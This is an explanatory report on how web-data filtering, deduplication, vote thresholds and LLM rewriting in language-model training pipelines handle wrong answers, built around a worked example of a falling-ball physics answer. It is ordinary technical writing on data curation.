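# How web quality filters shape what language models learn about reasoning and truthfulness

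## What is a web quality filter, and how does it score a page?

A web quality filter is an automatic rule or model that decides which web pages a language model trains on, or how many times each page appears in the training text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from web pages. Many developers take those pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the archive holds around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month. Much of it is junk, such as navigation menus, error messages, keyword lists for search engines, and boilerplate repeated across thousands of sites, so developers discard nearly all of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026)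 reports that one widely copied recipe, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1% of the text in a sample of the archive.

Common web quality filters score pages by their wording, layout, topic and resemblance to a set of good examples. Popularity also affects the score, because some of those examples are posts that Reddit users upvoted. None of the common filters checks whether a page is true. This matters because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, for example on a forum, where anyone can answer.

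Three terms help describe what might go wrong in the model. Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's statements are true. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that make the model's answers less accurate or candid.

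### How a model learns from a page

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each point, called the loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

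"Right" here means only "what the author of the page typed". If the author typed a wrong number, training lowers the model's loss by making that number more probable, just as it would with a correct one.

Language models are trained in stages. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because all of their training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. Midtraining adds 100 billion selected tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, and a short third stage teaches the model to handle long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, the developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example replies, training it on pairs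 of better and worse replies, and finally applying reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Web quality filters are mostly used in building the base model, which takes over 90% of the computing.

### One forum page enters the pipeline

Suppose someone on a physics forum asks how long a ball dropped from a 20-metre roof takes to hit the ground, and the whole page is about 300 words long. In the most popular reply, a user explains that distance equals half of $g$ times the time squared. With $g$ rounded to 10, the time squared is 4, so the ball lands after 2 seconds. A second version of the page is identical except that the user forgets to take the square root and, just as confidently, gives the final answer as 4 seconds.

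The archive stores the page as HTML, with the menu, advertisements and "log in to reply" button mixed in among the posts, so an extraction program has to pull out the prose. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much menu text and ran their own extractor on the HTML instead. The choice of extractor affects how well the trained model performs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained otherwise identical models on text from three extractors and compared them on CORE, an average of 22 benchmark tasks rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7, while the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5. An experiment that changes one ingredient of training and compares the resulting models is called an ablation,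 and most of the evidence about filters comes from ablations.

Language detection usually comes next. The standard tool is fastText, a small text classifier from Facebook. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) used a version that recognises 176 languages from short runs of characters and processes a thousand documents a second on one processor core. It kept a page if the most likely language scored above 0.5. FineWeb requires a score of at least 0.65 for English. When Mohri and colleagues applied an English filter alone, 28.2% of the tokens remained. Both versions of the forum page are in plain English, so both pass.

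### Rules about form

The oldest quality filters still in wide use are lists of hand-written rules. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's C4 corpus, whose filter keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It discards pages with fewer than five sentences, any word from a public list of obscenities, or a curly bracket. The bracket rule is meant to remove stray computer code, but LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, also uses curly brackets, so the filter would discard a whole page of the physics forum over one typeset square root. It would also remove a reply that reads only "t = 2 s", because the line doesn't end in a full stop.

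DeepMind wrote a different list of rules for its Gopher model. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters. Hash signs or ellipses may not exceed one for every ten words. At most 90% of lines may start with a bullet point, and at most 30% may end with an ellipsis. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of eight common words: *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with*. Thirteen more thresholds catch repetition. For example, the filter removes a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent pair of words accounts for more than 20% of its characters.

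These rules are crude but effective. DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on each successive version of its web data, and the models trained on text filtered by the simple rules did much better on its tests than those trained on unfiltered text. Penedo and colleagues tried the C4 rules one by one and found that the punctuation rule gave the biggest gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description. But it removed around 30% of all tokens, which they thought was too many, so they replaced it with a looser rule that drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the punctuation rule, applied to paragraphs, beat both the full C4 list and the full Gopher list, and that adding it to the Gopher rules worked best.

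Penedo and colleagues also changed how people arrive at such rules. Earlier lists came from looking at pages and noticing what was wrong with them. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of one crawl, and turned those whose distributions differed into 16 candidate rules. They kept three after running ablations. This method is more disciplined than intuition, but it is no closer to a test of accuracy because it selects rules that raise benchmark scores.

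Heuristic rules measure counts and ratios, and Albalak and colleagues write that they "do not judge the quality or content of a document". Changing 2 seconds to 4 seconds doesn't alter the word count, the punctuation or any ratio in either list, so the right page and the wrong one either both pass or both fail.

The Gopher rules are still in use. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts the stop-word rule to other languages by finding each language's most frequent words, and keeps the requirement of two per page. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses fastText language detection and the Gopher limits of 50 to 100,000 words and 3 to 10 characters per word, unchanged after five years.

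### Deduplication treats the right and wrong answers as copies

Much of the text on the web is duplicated, and training on many copies of the same text wastes compute and makes the model more likely to memorise it. Pipelines therefore remove duplicates. For the two versions of the forum page, this step matters more than the rules do, because it may remove one of them.

Wenzek and colleagues remove repeated paragraphs. Before comparing paragraphs, they convert the text to lower case, strip the punctuation and replace every number with a 0. The pipeline therefore treats "The ball lands after 2 seconds" and "The ball lands after 4 seconds" as copies, even though only one is correct, and the numbers play no part in which one it keeps.

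Most newer pipelines use MinHash, which looks for near-copies. Penedo and colleagues break each document into overlapping runs of five words and apply 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number and keeps the smallest. Two documents agree on any one of these smallest numbers with probability $s$, the share of runs they have in common. The 112 values fall into 14 groups of 8, and the documents count as duplicates if all 8 values match in at least one group. The chance of that is

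$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

At a similarity of 0.75 the chance of a match is 77%, and at 0.85 it is 98.8%. The forum page has 300 words, so it has 296 five-word runs. Changing one number in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.967. At that level the procedure would miss the match less than once in a hundred million tries. FineWeb then keeps one document from the cluster at random, while Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date.

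This is an extreme case, since in practice a wrong answer rarely has the same wording as a correct one. But it shows that deduplication compares wording, so it treats two texts that use the same words as duplicates even when they say opposite things.

Deduplication can also change the average quality of a corpus unexpectedly. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, and the result barely improved on data with no deduplication. In one old snapshot, they compared the 10% of text that survived with the 90% that had been removed. The surviving text was worse, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages get crawled again and copied, so the pages that appear only once are often ones that nobody wanted. They switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

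### Perplexity, or distance from Wikipedia

Rules can reject gibberish, but a pipeline needs a score to rank two ordinary pages. One method produces this score with a small language model trained on text that the developers already trust.

Wenzek and colleagues trained such a model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. It is a 5-gram model, meaning that it predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of which sequences occur in Wikipedia. They then computed how badly the model predicts each paragraph of a web page. The measure is perplexity:

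$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_{i-4},\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. Text that resembles Wikipedia gets a low perplexity. The pipeline sorts the pages of each language by perplexity and cuts them into three equal parts, the head, the middle and the tail.

Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a set of analogy tests, against 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail, so the ranking does reflect a real difference in the text. Journalism and other polished writing landed in the head. The tail contained keyword lists, but Wenzek and colleagues also found valid text there, such as chatty blog comments and specialised forums with their own jargon, which scored poorly because their vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's. They therefore chose not to delete anything based on its score. The CC-100 corpus, which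 others built with the same method, keeps only the low-perplexity text.

The wrong number barely changes the perplexity. Suppose the answer sits in a paragraph of 100 tokens, and the Wikipedia model assigns "4" half the probability of "2" at that spot. Writing "4" then moves the average in the formula by $\log 2/100$, about 0.007, and raises the perplexity by 0.7%. A spelling mistake or two would raise it more. The wrong number could just as easily lower the perplexity, since the model's counts reflect which numbers tend to precede "seconds" in Wikipedia, regardless of how long a ball takes to fall.

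For Gopher, DeepMind considered ranking pages by the likelihood a language model assigned to their text, but decided against it. *Scaling Language Models* notes that highly probable text, such as repetitive text, isn't necessarily good, and that the method takes a lot of computation and may introduce unintended bias. DeepMind also worried that classifiers trained on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia might remove text in certain dialects and writing styles. Most of the field has since adopted classifiers anyway because they lead to higher benchmark scores.

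### Classifiers and their reference sets

A classifier-based filter scores a page with a small trained model. The developers pick a reference set of texts that will count as high quality and a sample of ordinary web pages. They train a classifier to tell the two apart, run it over the whole corpus, and keep the pages that look most like the reference texts.

OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3 (upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI let some low-scoring pages through at random, since no reference set contains every kind of good text. Two 2024 projects that have since shaped the practice define "quality" quite differently.

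To build FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, grade 460,000 random web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Grading all of FineWeb this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a linear regression to predict Llama's grade from a page's embedding, a list of numbers produced by an existing model. They used 410,000 of the graded pages for training and 50,000 for checking. The filter keeps pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more, which leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

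Under the grading prompt, a page can earn up to five points, one for each criterion it meets. It gets the first if it "provides some basic information relevant to educational topics" and the second if it addresses elements of education, even if the writing is disorganised. The third is for a page that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula", and the fourth is for textbook-like material with "a clear and consistent writing style". The fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching, with detailed reasoning and an "easy to follow" style. The prompt sets the level at primary and grade school because Llama would otherwise have favoured technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

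None of the points depends on whether the content is correct. Llama may still give a page a lower grade when it detects an error, and a 70-billion-parameter model would detect that a ball does not take 4 seconds to fall 20 metres if it did the calculation. But the prompt does not tell it to check, and the filter can penalize such errors only if the linear model can pick them up from a general-purpose summary of the page. The linear model reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3 (F1 combines the share of selected pages that belong there with the share of qualifying pages that the filter finds). This score measures agreement with Llama's grades, not with teachers' judgments or the facts.

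The filter raised test scores substantially. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects, compared with 33% for the same model trained on plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. Because these tests have right answers, the gains are evidence that the filter does more than improve style. However, the tests also cover the same school-like material that the prompt selects for.

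Li and colleagues trained the DataComp-LM (DCLM) filter without a grader. The filter is a fastText classifier trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages that had already passed a set of rules. Some of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model replies, of the kind that developers normally use in post-training. The rest were high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where members of the public answer requests for simple explanations. Pages scoring in the top 10% make up DCLM-Baseline.

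They chose this reference set by testing alternatives. The table gives their results for models of about 7 billion parameters that differ only in the reference set or the cutoff.

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 + r/ExplainLikeImFive | top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's) | top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
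| OpenWebText2 | top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 + r/ExplainLikeImFive | top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 + r/ExplainLikeImFive | top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

A lead of 3.5 points on CORE over the next best set is substantial. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence, since guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test and most of these models score close to that. Li and colleagues also say they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary from run to run. The comparison combines OpenHermes with the Reddit answers, so it does not show how much the Reddit answers contribute on their own.

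OpenWebText2, an open re-creation of WebText, also relies on Reddit scores, but for links instead of explanations, and it came last. In a separate test with smaller models, Li and colleagues kept the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure of how much other pages link to a page. This gave a CORE score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 for the same data without that filter. Perplexity filtering gave 29.0, asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and the fastText classifier gave 30.2. Popularity alone therefore doesn't seem to help. The more likely reason is the format, a question or request followed by a clear explanation, which many benchmark tasks also use.

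Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of little use in picking good training data. In this literature, a "high-quality" page has come to mean one that improves the benchmark scores of a model trained on pages like it, which is far from what a careful reader would mean by the term.

### What the score measures

There is a neat way to write down what a perfect classifier would compute. Let HQ stand for the reference set and LQ for the raw web, and let $p_{HQ}(x)$ and $p_{LQ}(x)$ be how common a page like $x$ is in each. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, then by Bayes' rule the probability that $x$ came from the reference set is

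$$s(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}.$$

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a page's score $s$ depends only on the density ratio $r=p_{HQ}/p_{LQ}$, since dividing through by $p_{LQ}$ gives $s=r/(r+1)$. If a page is three times as common in the reference set as on the raw web, its score is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. If it is half as common, its score is 0.5/(0.5+1), or about 0.33.

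A page therefore scores high only if it is fairly typical of the reference set and also untypical of the web. Suppose page A has a density of 6 in the reference set and 4 on the web, in the same units, while page B has densities of 3 and 1. Page A is twice as typical of the reference set as page B, but its ratio is 1.5 and its score is 0.6. Page B has a ratio of 3 and a score of 0.75, so it ranks higher.

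Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus, filtered using several reference sets. As the selection got stricter, accuracy on grade-school science questions generally rose. But for most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the reference texts only up to a point, then got worse, sometimes ending up below a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. That should not happen if the filter is finding text like the reference set. The researchers argue that the classifier mostly selects against the noisy bulk of the web, and so captures only the part of the reference set that differs most from it. They conclude that the "quality" it captures is close to similarity of style or domain.

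Under this formula, a factual error such as replacing 2 seconds with 4 seconds lowers the score only if the error is rarer in the reference set, relative to its correct version, than on the web at large. Suppose the reference answers are somewhat more careful than the web, so that the wrong version's ratio is 10% lower. The ratio then falls from 3 to 2.7 and the score from 0.75 to 0.73. If the error is as common in the reference answers as on the web, the score does not change. If Reddit voters happen to like a particular misconception, pages that repeat it score higher.

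Unlike a perfect classifier, the real one in DCLM works with single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It averages their learned values and turns the average into a score. The 300-word forum page has 300 words and 299 pairs, and changing the number alters one word and two pairs, or 3 items out of 599. Even if each of these shifted by two units on the classifier's log-odds scale, the average would shift by about 0.01 and a score of 0.75 would move by about 0.002. These numbers are illustrative, but averaging over the whole page dilutes any small edit. By contrast, rewriting the same wrong answer as a friendly explanation changes hundreds of items.

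### Olmo 3 and the end of the single cutoff

All these methods are still in use, usually in sequence. Olmo 3 is an example from the end of 2025. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 38.8 billion using fastText language detection and rules about length, symbols and repetition. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a final pass to remove repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

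The quality classifier, applied next, follows the DCLM recipe. It uses OpenHermes 2.5 and the r/ExplainLikeImFive answers as positive examples, and it adds two collections of chats with AI assistants, UltraChat and WildChat. The negative examples are 30 gigabytes of web text from DCLM's rule-filtered data. The added chats move the positive examples further from Wikipedia's edited prose and closer to helpful replies. A forum page in which one person asks a question and another patiently explains is about as close to these examples as ordinary web text gets, but its score depends on the average over the whole page, including any chatter.

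Olmo 3's pipeline differs from DCLM's mainly in the steps after scoring. A second classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics. Within each topic, the pipeline ranks pages by quality score and divides them into 20 tiers of 5% each, for a total of 480 bins. It therefore ranks the physics thread only against other pages on science and mathematics.

Ettinger and colleagues use a rising curve to set how many times the pages in each quality tier appear in the training text, rather than keeping every page above a single cutoff once and dropping the rest. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times, a maximum they settled on by experiment. The area under the curve is the average number of times a page appears, and they choose it so that each topic supplies its planned share of the tokens. If the area is 1, for instance, the topic supplies as many tokens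 as it originally held, and 35% of them come from the top 5% of its pages ($0.05\times7=0.35$).

They report that when good data is scarce, repeating the very best pages and taking fewer of the others gives better results than a cutoff. To get 250 billion tokens out of a trillion, a cutoff would take the best quarter once. They set the topic shares through another round of experiments, training many tiny models on different mixtures and using a regression to predict which mixture would do best on the benchmarks. For web text, the chosen mixture leaned strongly towards science, mathematics and software.

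A scoring mistake matters more when the model trains on the same page repeatedly. A fluent wrong answer that passes a cutoff counts once, but under the curve, the model trains on the thread with the 4-second answer up to seven times if that thread reaches the top tier of its topic.

Filtering will be around for a while, but it may not last. Mohri and colleagues compared five filters with no filter on a small sample of Common Crawl, training models for many passes over the data. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text, given enough training. For the full 240-trillion-token archive, they estimate that using no filter may overtake a standard set of rules at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training, about ninety million times the compute of the largest run in DCLM's benchmark.

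The paper says that "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data" could still harm a large model, but reports finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl. However, its main measure is how well a model predicts held-out web and synthetic text, and learning a common error makes a model better at predicting pages that contain it.

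## How do pipelines handle forum, question-and-answer and homework-help text?

Forum pages that reach a training corpus through Common Crawl go through the same filters as other web pages. But developers also collect answers directly from forums, question-and-answer sites and homework-help sites, and they have special rules for this text. Some use readers' votes to decide what to keep, and some have a language model rewrite the posts. Others extract the questions and answers and discard the rest of the page. These methods affect wrong answers in quite different ways, and few include a check of whether an answer is right.

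### Votes as a gate

Readers of Reddit and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites can vote posts up or down. The resulting score, which Reddit calls karma, costs developers nothing and exists for hundreds of millions of posts.

For WebText, the 2019 corpus behind GPT-2, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, but left out the Reddit discussions. OpenAI treated the score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny, though users can upvote a link without opening it.

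The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, used votes to filter individual answers. For each Stack Exchange question, it kept only the top answers with at least three upvotes, up to a maximum of three. Meta used votes less strictly for its first LLaMA model in 2023. It took text from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score.

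Suppose the question about the ball dropped from a 20-metre roof appears on Stack Exchange. The wrong answer, "4 seconds", has twelve upvotes, while the correct answer, "2 seconds", was posted a day later and has only two upvotes. The Pile's rule would keep only the wrong answer in the training data, while LLaMA's would keep both and put the wrong one first.

*Dolma*, the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus of three trillion tokens, includes text from Reddit. It draws on 378 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) and comments (the replies), written between December 2005 and March 2023. The filters remove comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000. They also remove comments with a vote score below 3, posts that authors deleted or moderators took down, and posts their authors marked as over 18. A blocklist excludes 26,123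 subreddits (topic forums) that Reddit had banned or that carry adult material. After filtering, Reddit supplies 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus.

*Dolma* justifies its vote rule by saying that low scores are more common on comments deep in a thread and on content that tends to set off heated exchanges. This reason is unrelated to correctness. Unfortunately, both descriptions fit corrections fairly well, because a correction always sits below the comment it corrects, and telling people they are wrong often starts an argument.

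The length rule is probably harsher. "You forgot the square root. It's 2 seconds." has 43 characters and would have to be nearly twelve times as long to pass. A confident 150-word explanation that reaches the wrong answer, 4 seconds, passes the length rule and then needs a score of only 3.

### What a reply loses without its thread

A Reddit thread branches, but a training document is a single run of text, so developers have to flatten the thread. For *Dolma*, the Allen Institute compared three ways to do this. "Atomic content" makes every submission and every comment its own document. "Partial threads" joins a thread's comments into a dialogue but keeps the submission separate. "Full threads" puts the submission and all its comments into one document.

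The institute trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on each version, for up to 150 billion tokens, and atomic content gave the best results. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join posts together hurts training, but they left that question to future work. Their eight tests cover areas such as science questions, common sense and reading comprehension, but none measures whether a model repeats or notices popular mistakes.

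A model trained on the full falling-ball thread still trains on the wrong "4", because every token contributes to the loss. But it must then predict the next comment, and "you forgot the square root" is hard to predict unless the model has detected that the square root is missing. The full thread therefore gives the model some practice in detecting the error and puts the objection next to the claim.

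With atomic content, a wrong explanation is stored without the correction that followed it. The correction, if it passes the rules, becomes a separate document that doesn't include the claim it disputes. The comment is also separated from the question it answers. For example, "It lands after 4 seconds" is false for an object dropped from a 20-metre roof but true for one dropped from an 80-metre roof (with $g$ rounded to 10), and the comment alone may not mention the height.

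This argument follows from how training works, and the ablation neither confirms nor refutes it. A fair test would be to train models on the same threads in both formats, then ask them questions that Reddit users often answer incorrectly.

### Rewriting Reddit as flashcards

By 2025 the institute had stopped using Reddit as a separate pretraining source. Ettinger and colleagues list the sources for Olmo 3 as web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, research papers in LaTeX, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The web pages can still include forum pages, and answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive still help to train the quality classifier.

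Reddit text returns in midtraining as multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues picked out subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the questions from submission-comment pairs. They used seven question formats for variety and named the result Reddit-to-Flashcards. The full set has 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion went into the 100-billion-token midtraining mix. This portion is the mix's largest source of question-answer text, with about 101 million documents averaging 58 tokens each.

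To test the flashcards, researchers continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, half flashcards and half web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

The model trained on flashcards scored 3 points higher on MMLU and over 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the flashcards as multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) show how much the format can matter by fine-tuning copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on different science datasets. The copy trained on Nemotron-Science, which relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, scored 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 23.4 on SciBench, where the model has to compute its answers. The copy trained on a set of textbook questions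 scored 55.5 on MMLU-Pro and 44.1 on SciBench. So a three-point gain on MMLU isn't strong evidence that the flashcards are accurate.

Rewriting can also make a crowd answer look more certain than it was. A commenter might answer a question about a falling ball with "about 4 seconds, I think" and get two sceptical replies. A flashcard made from that comment marks one option as correct and leaves out the replies. GPT-4o-mini might fix an error while rewriting, and in this example it probably would. But neither the choice of subreddits nor the rewriting includes a check against an outside source, so the answer key depends on what the commenter wrote and what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. The same midtraining mix also contains problems whose answers are checked by a Python program, but a program can't check most of what people discuss on Reddit.

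### Mining quiz and homework sites

Quiz and homework-help sites already pair questions with answers, but the pairs are scattered among menus and advertisements. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extracted these pairs on a large scale for fine-tuning.

*MAmmoTH2: Scaling Instructions from the Web* describes a pipeline that started with 100,000 exam problems from several educational websites. The researchers trained a fastText classifier to tell these from 100,000 random pages of Common Crawl. The classifier found 100 billion tokens of similar text, which they used only to identify promising websites. They grouped the pages by site, ignored sites with 1,000 pages or fewer, and had GPT-3.5 choose the ones likely to contain questions and answers. This cut about 600,000 sites to 50,000. Pages from the chosen sites became the positive examples for a second classifier, which found 40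 billion tokens. GPT-4 then filtered the sites again, leaving 18 million pages.

Up to this point, no step has examined an answer. The classifiers respond to wording, and the GPT models judge whole websites.

Yue and colleagues next used rules to strip out advertisements and boilerplate, then had Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, extract any question-and-answer pairs from each page. The model returned none for about 70% of the pages, and the rest yielded roughly 5 million pairs. Yue and colleagues also removed pages that shared a run of ten words with the questions or answers in their benchmarks.

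In the last step, refinement, Qwen-72B and another open model, Mixtral 8×22B, rewrote the pairs to remove stray text and fix the formatting. Using two models turned 5 million pairs into 10 million. Many sites had given only the answer, so the models also tried to add the "intermediate reasoning steps leading to the given answer".

Under that wording, if the website has "4 seconds", the model's task is to write steps that arrive at 4 seconds. In one published example, the problem is to find the distance from the point $(\tfrac{3}{2},\tfrac{3}{2})$ to a line, and the website gave only the result, $61\sqrt{2/905}$. The refined answer gives the distance formula, substitutes the numbers, and then presents $61\sqrt{2/905}$ without doing the remaining arithmetic. The result is right (it is about 2.87), but the added steps didn't test it, and the same text would look just as convincing with a wrong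 number.

The models sometimes replace the website's answer instead. In another example, the question asks for the two main ways of classifying minerals, and the website's answer lists lustre, streak, breakage and hardness. The refined answer is physical and chemical properties. Yue and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it does fit the question better. But the new answer came from the model's memory, and a model could replace a right answer with a wrong one in the same way.

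Yue and colleagues had annotators compare 50 randomly chosen refined pairs with the extracted versions. Refinement had improved 78% of them and introduced made-up content into 10%. Because that 10% is only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. At 10%, a dataset of this size would contain a million pairs with errors that a model had added. Neither percentage counts errors that were already on the website.

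Yue and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on increasing amounts of extracted and refined data, from one million to ten million pairs. They report that refined pairs consistently raised accuracy on competition mathematics, theorem-based problems and school science when the loss counted only the answers. Training on the raw web pages brought only limited gains. The full refined dataset raised Mistral-7B's average over seven reasoning tests by 14 points.

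Forums supplied 13% of the pairs, and exam-style pages from education sites supplied the other 87%. To compare the two sources, the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each part.

| Training data | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) | MMLU (science and maths) | TheoremQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.4 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 17.3 | 77.6 |
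| Forum pairs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 54.7 | 21.0 | 78.2 |
| Education-site pairs | 58.0 | 24.8 | 54.3 | 23.2 | 79.5 |

The forum pairs helped on all five tests, and the education sites did better on four of them. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the questions, but the education part is also about six and a half times as large, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison also can't show how much correct answers matter, because forums and exam sites also differ in tone, topic and layout.

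### Turning to textbooks

Fan and colleagues argue that it is hard to guarantee the accuracy of any reference answer taken from the web or written by a language model, because the web is now full of AI-generated text and language models make things up. For their TextbookReasoning dataset, they took questions and answers from about 12,800 university textbooks, relying on the people who wrote and edited the books to check the facts.

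The rest of the pipeline is much like Yue and colleagues'. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted 945,683 pairs from the books. DeepSeek-V3, a larger open model, then refined them and added missing steps, but unlike in theirs, the refining model was given the relevant passage of the book. Llama then filtered out pairs with contradictory reasoning, missing information or invalid answers. Removing these pairs, along with duplicates and benchmark questions, left 651,840. The filter does check answers, but it mostly catches those that contradict themselves or don't make sense. An answer that reaches 4 seconds through a tidy derivation with one step missing might well pass.

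In *MegaScience*, the model's average test score was 58.3 with the refined pairs and 13.2 with the unrefined ones. The unrefined pairs came from the same textbooks, so their facts can't have been much worse, and the 45-point gap comes mainly from the form of the answers. On the specialist science tests, which are largely multiple choice, the model scored 20.4 with the unrefined pairs, while random guessing on a four-option question gives 25. It was probably failing to produce answers that the scoring software could recognise. Fan and colleagues credit refinement with supplying good reasoning steps, which would also be a difference in form.

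A comparison with web-based data is more informative about the sources. Training the same starting model on NaturalReasoning, a set of questions and answers that a model wrote from web pages, gave an average score of 57.4, less than a point below the textbook data. NaturalReasoning has more questions (1.08 million), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source either. Still, these benchmarks give little evidence that textbook answers are much more accurate than web-based ones.

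Fan and colleagues still used web data. Their final dataset, also named MegaScience, has about 1.26 million questions, and 48% of them come from NaturalReasoning and Nemotron-Science, the two datasets whose answers they criticise. They had DeepSeek-V3 write new solutions to those questions.

The procedure for selecting the Nemotron-Science questions partly checked their reference answers. A small model attempted each question 16 times, and a larger model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for agreement with the reference answer. The procedure dropped questions with an average score above 9 as too easy and those with an average below 1 as probably faulty. When all 16 attempts disagree with the reference answer, that answer may well be wrong, but the question may also be too hard for a small model, and the score doesn't show which. A wrong reference answer that matches a common mistake would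 pass the filter, because some of the attempts would agree with it.

### Using forum answers to check a model

Art of Problem Solving is a website where students preparing for mathematics competitions post problems and discuss solutions. Crowd answers are probably at their most reliable here, since users care about getting the answer right and can prove it mathematically. Developers have used the site in several ways.

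The most direct way to use a forum thread is to take both the problem and the solution from it. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) describes a dataset that started from 1,076,712 discussions, of which 478,337 contained a mathematical question. The pipeline takes the question from the first post and looks for solutions in the later ones.

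*Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, uses formatting to help decide which posts to trust. Its collectors looked for posts with a hidden section labelled "solution" or a boxed final answer, assuming these were more likely to be correct. This is a reasonable guess, since people who typeset a boxed answer have usually taken some care, but a boxed answer can still be wrong.

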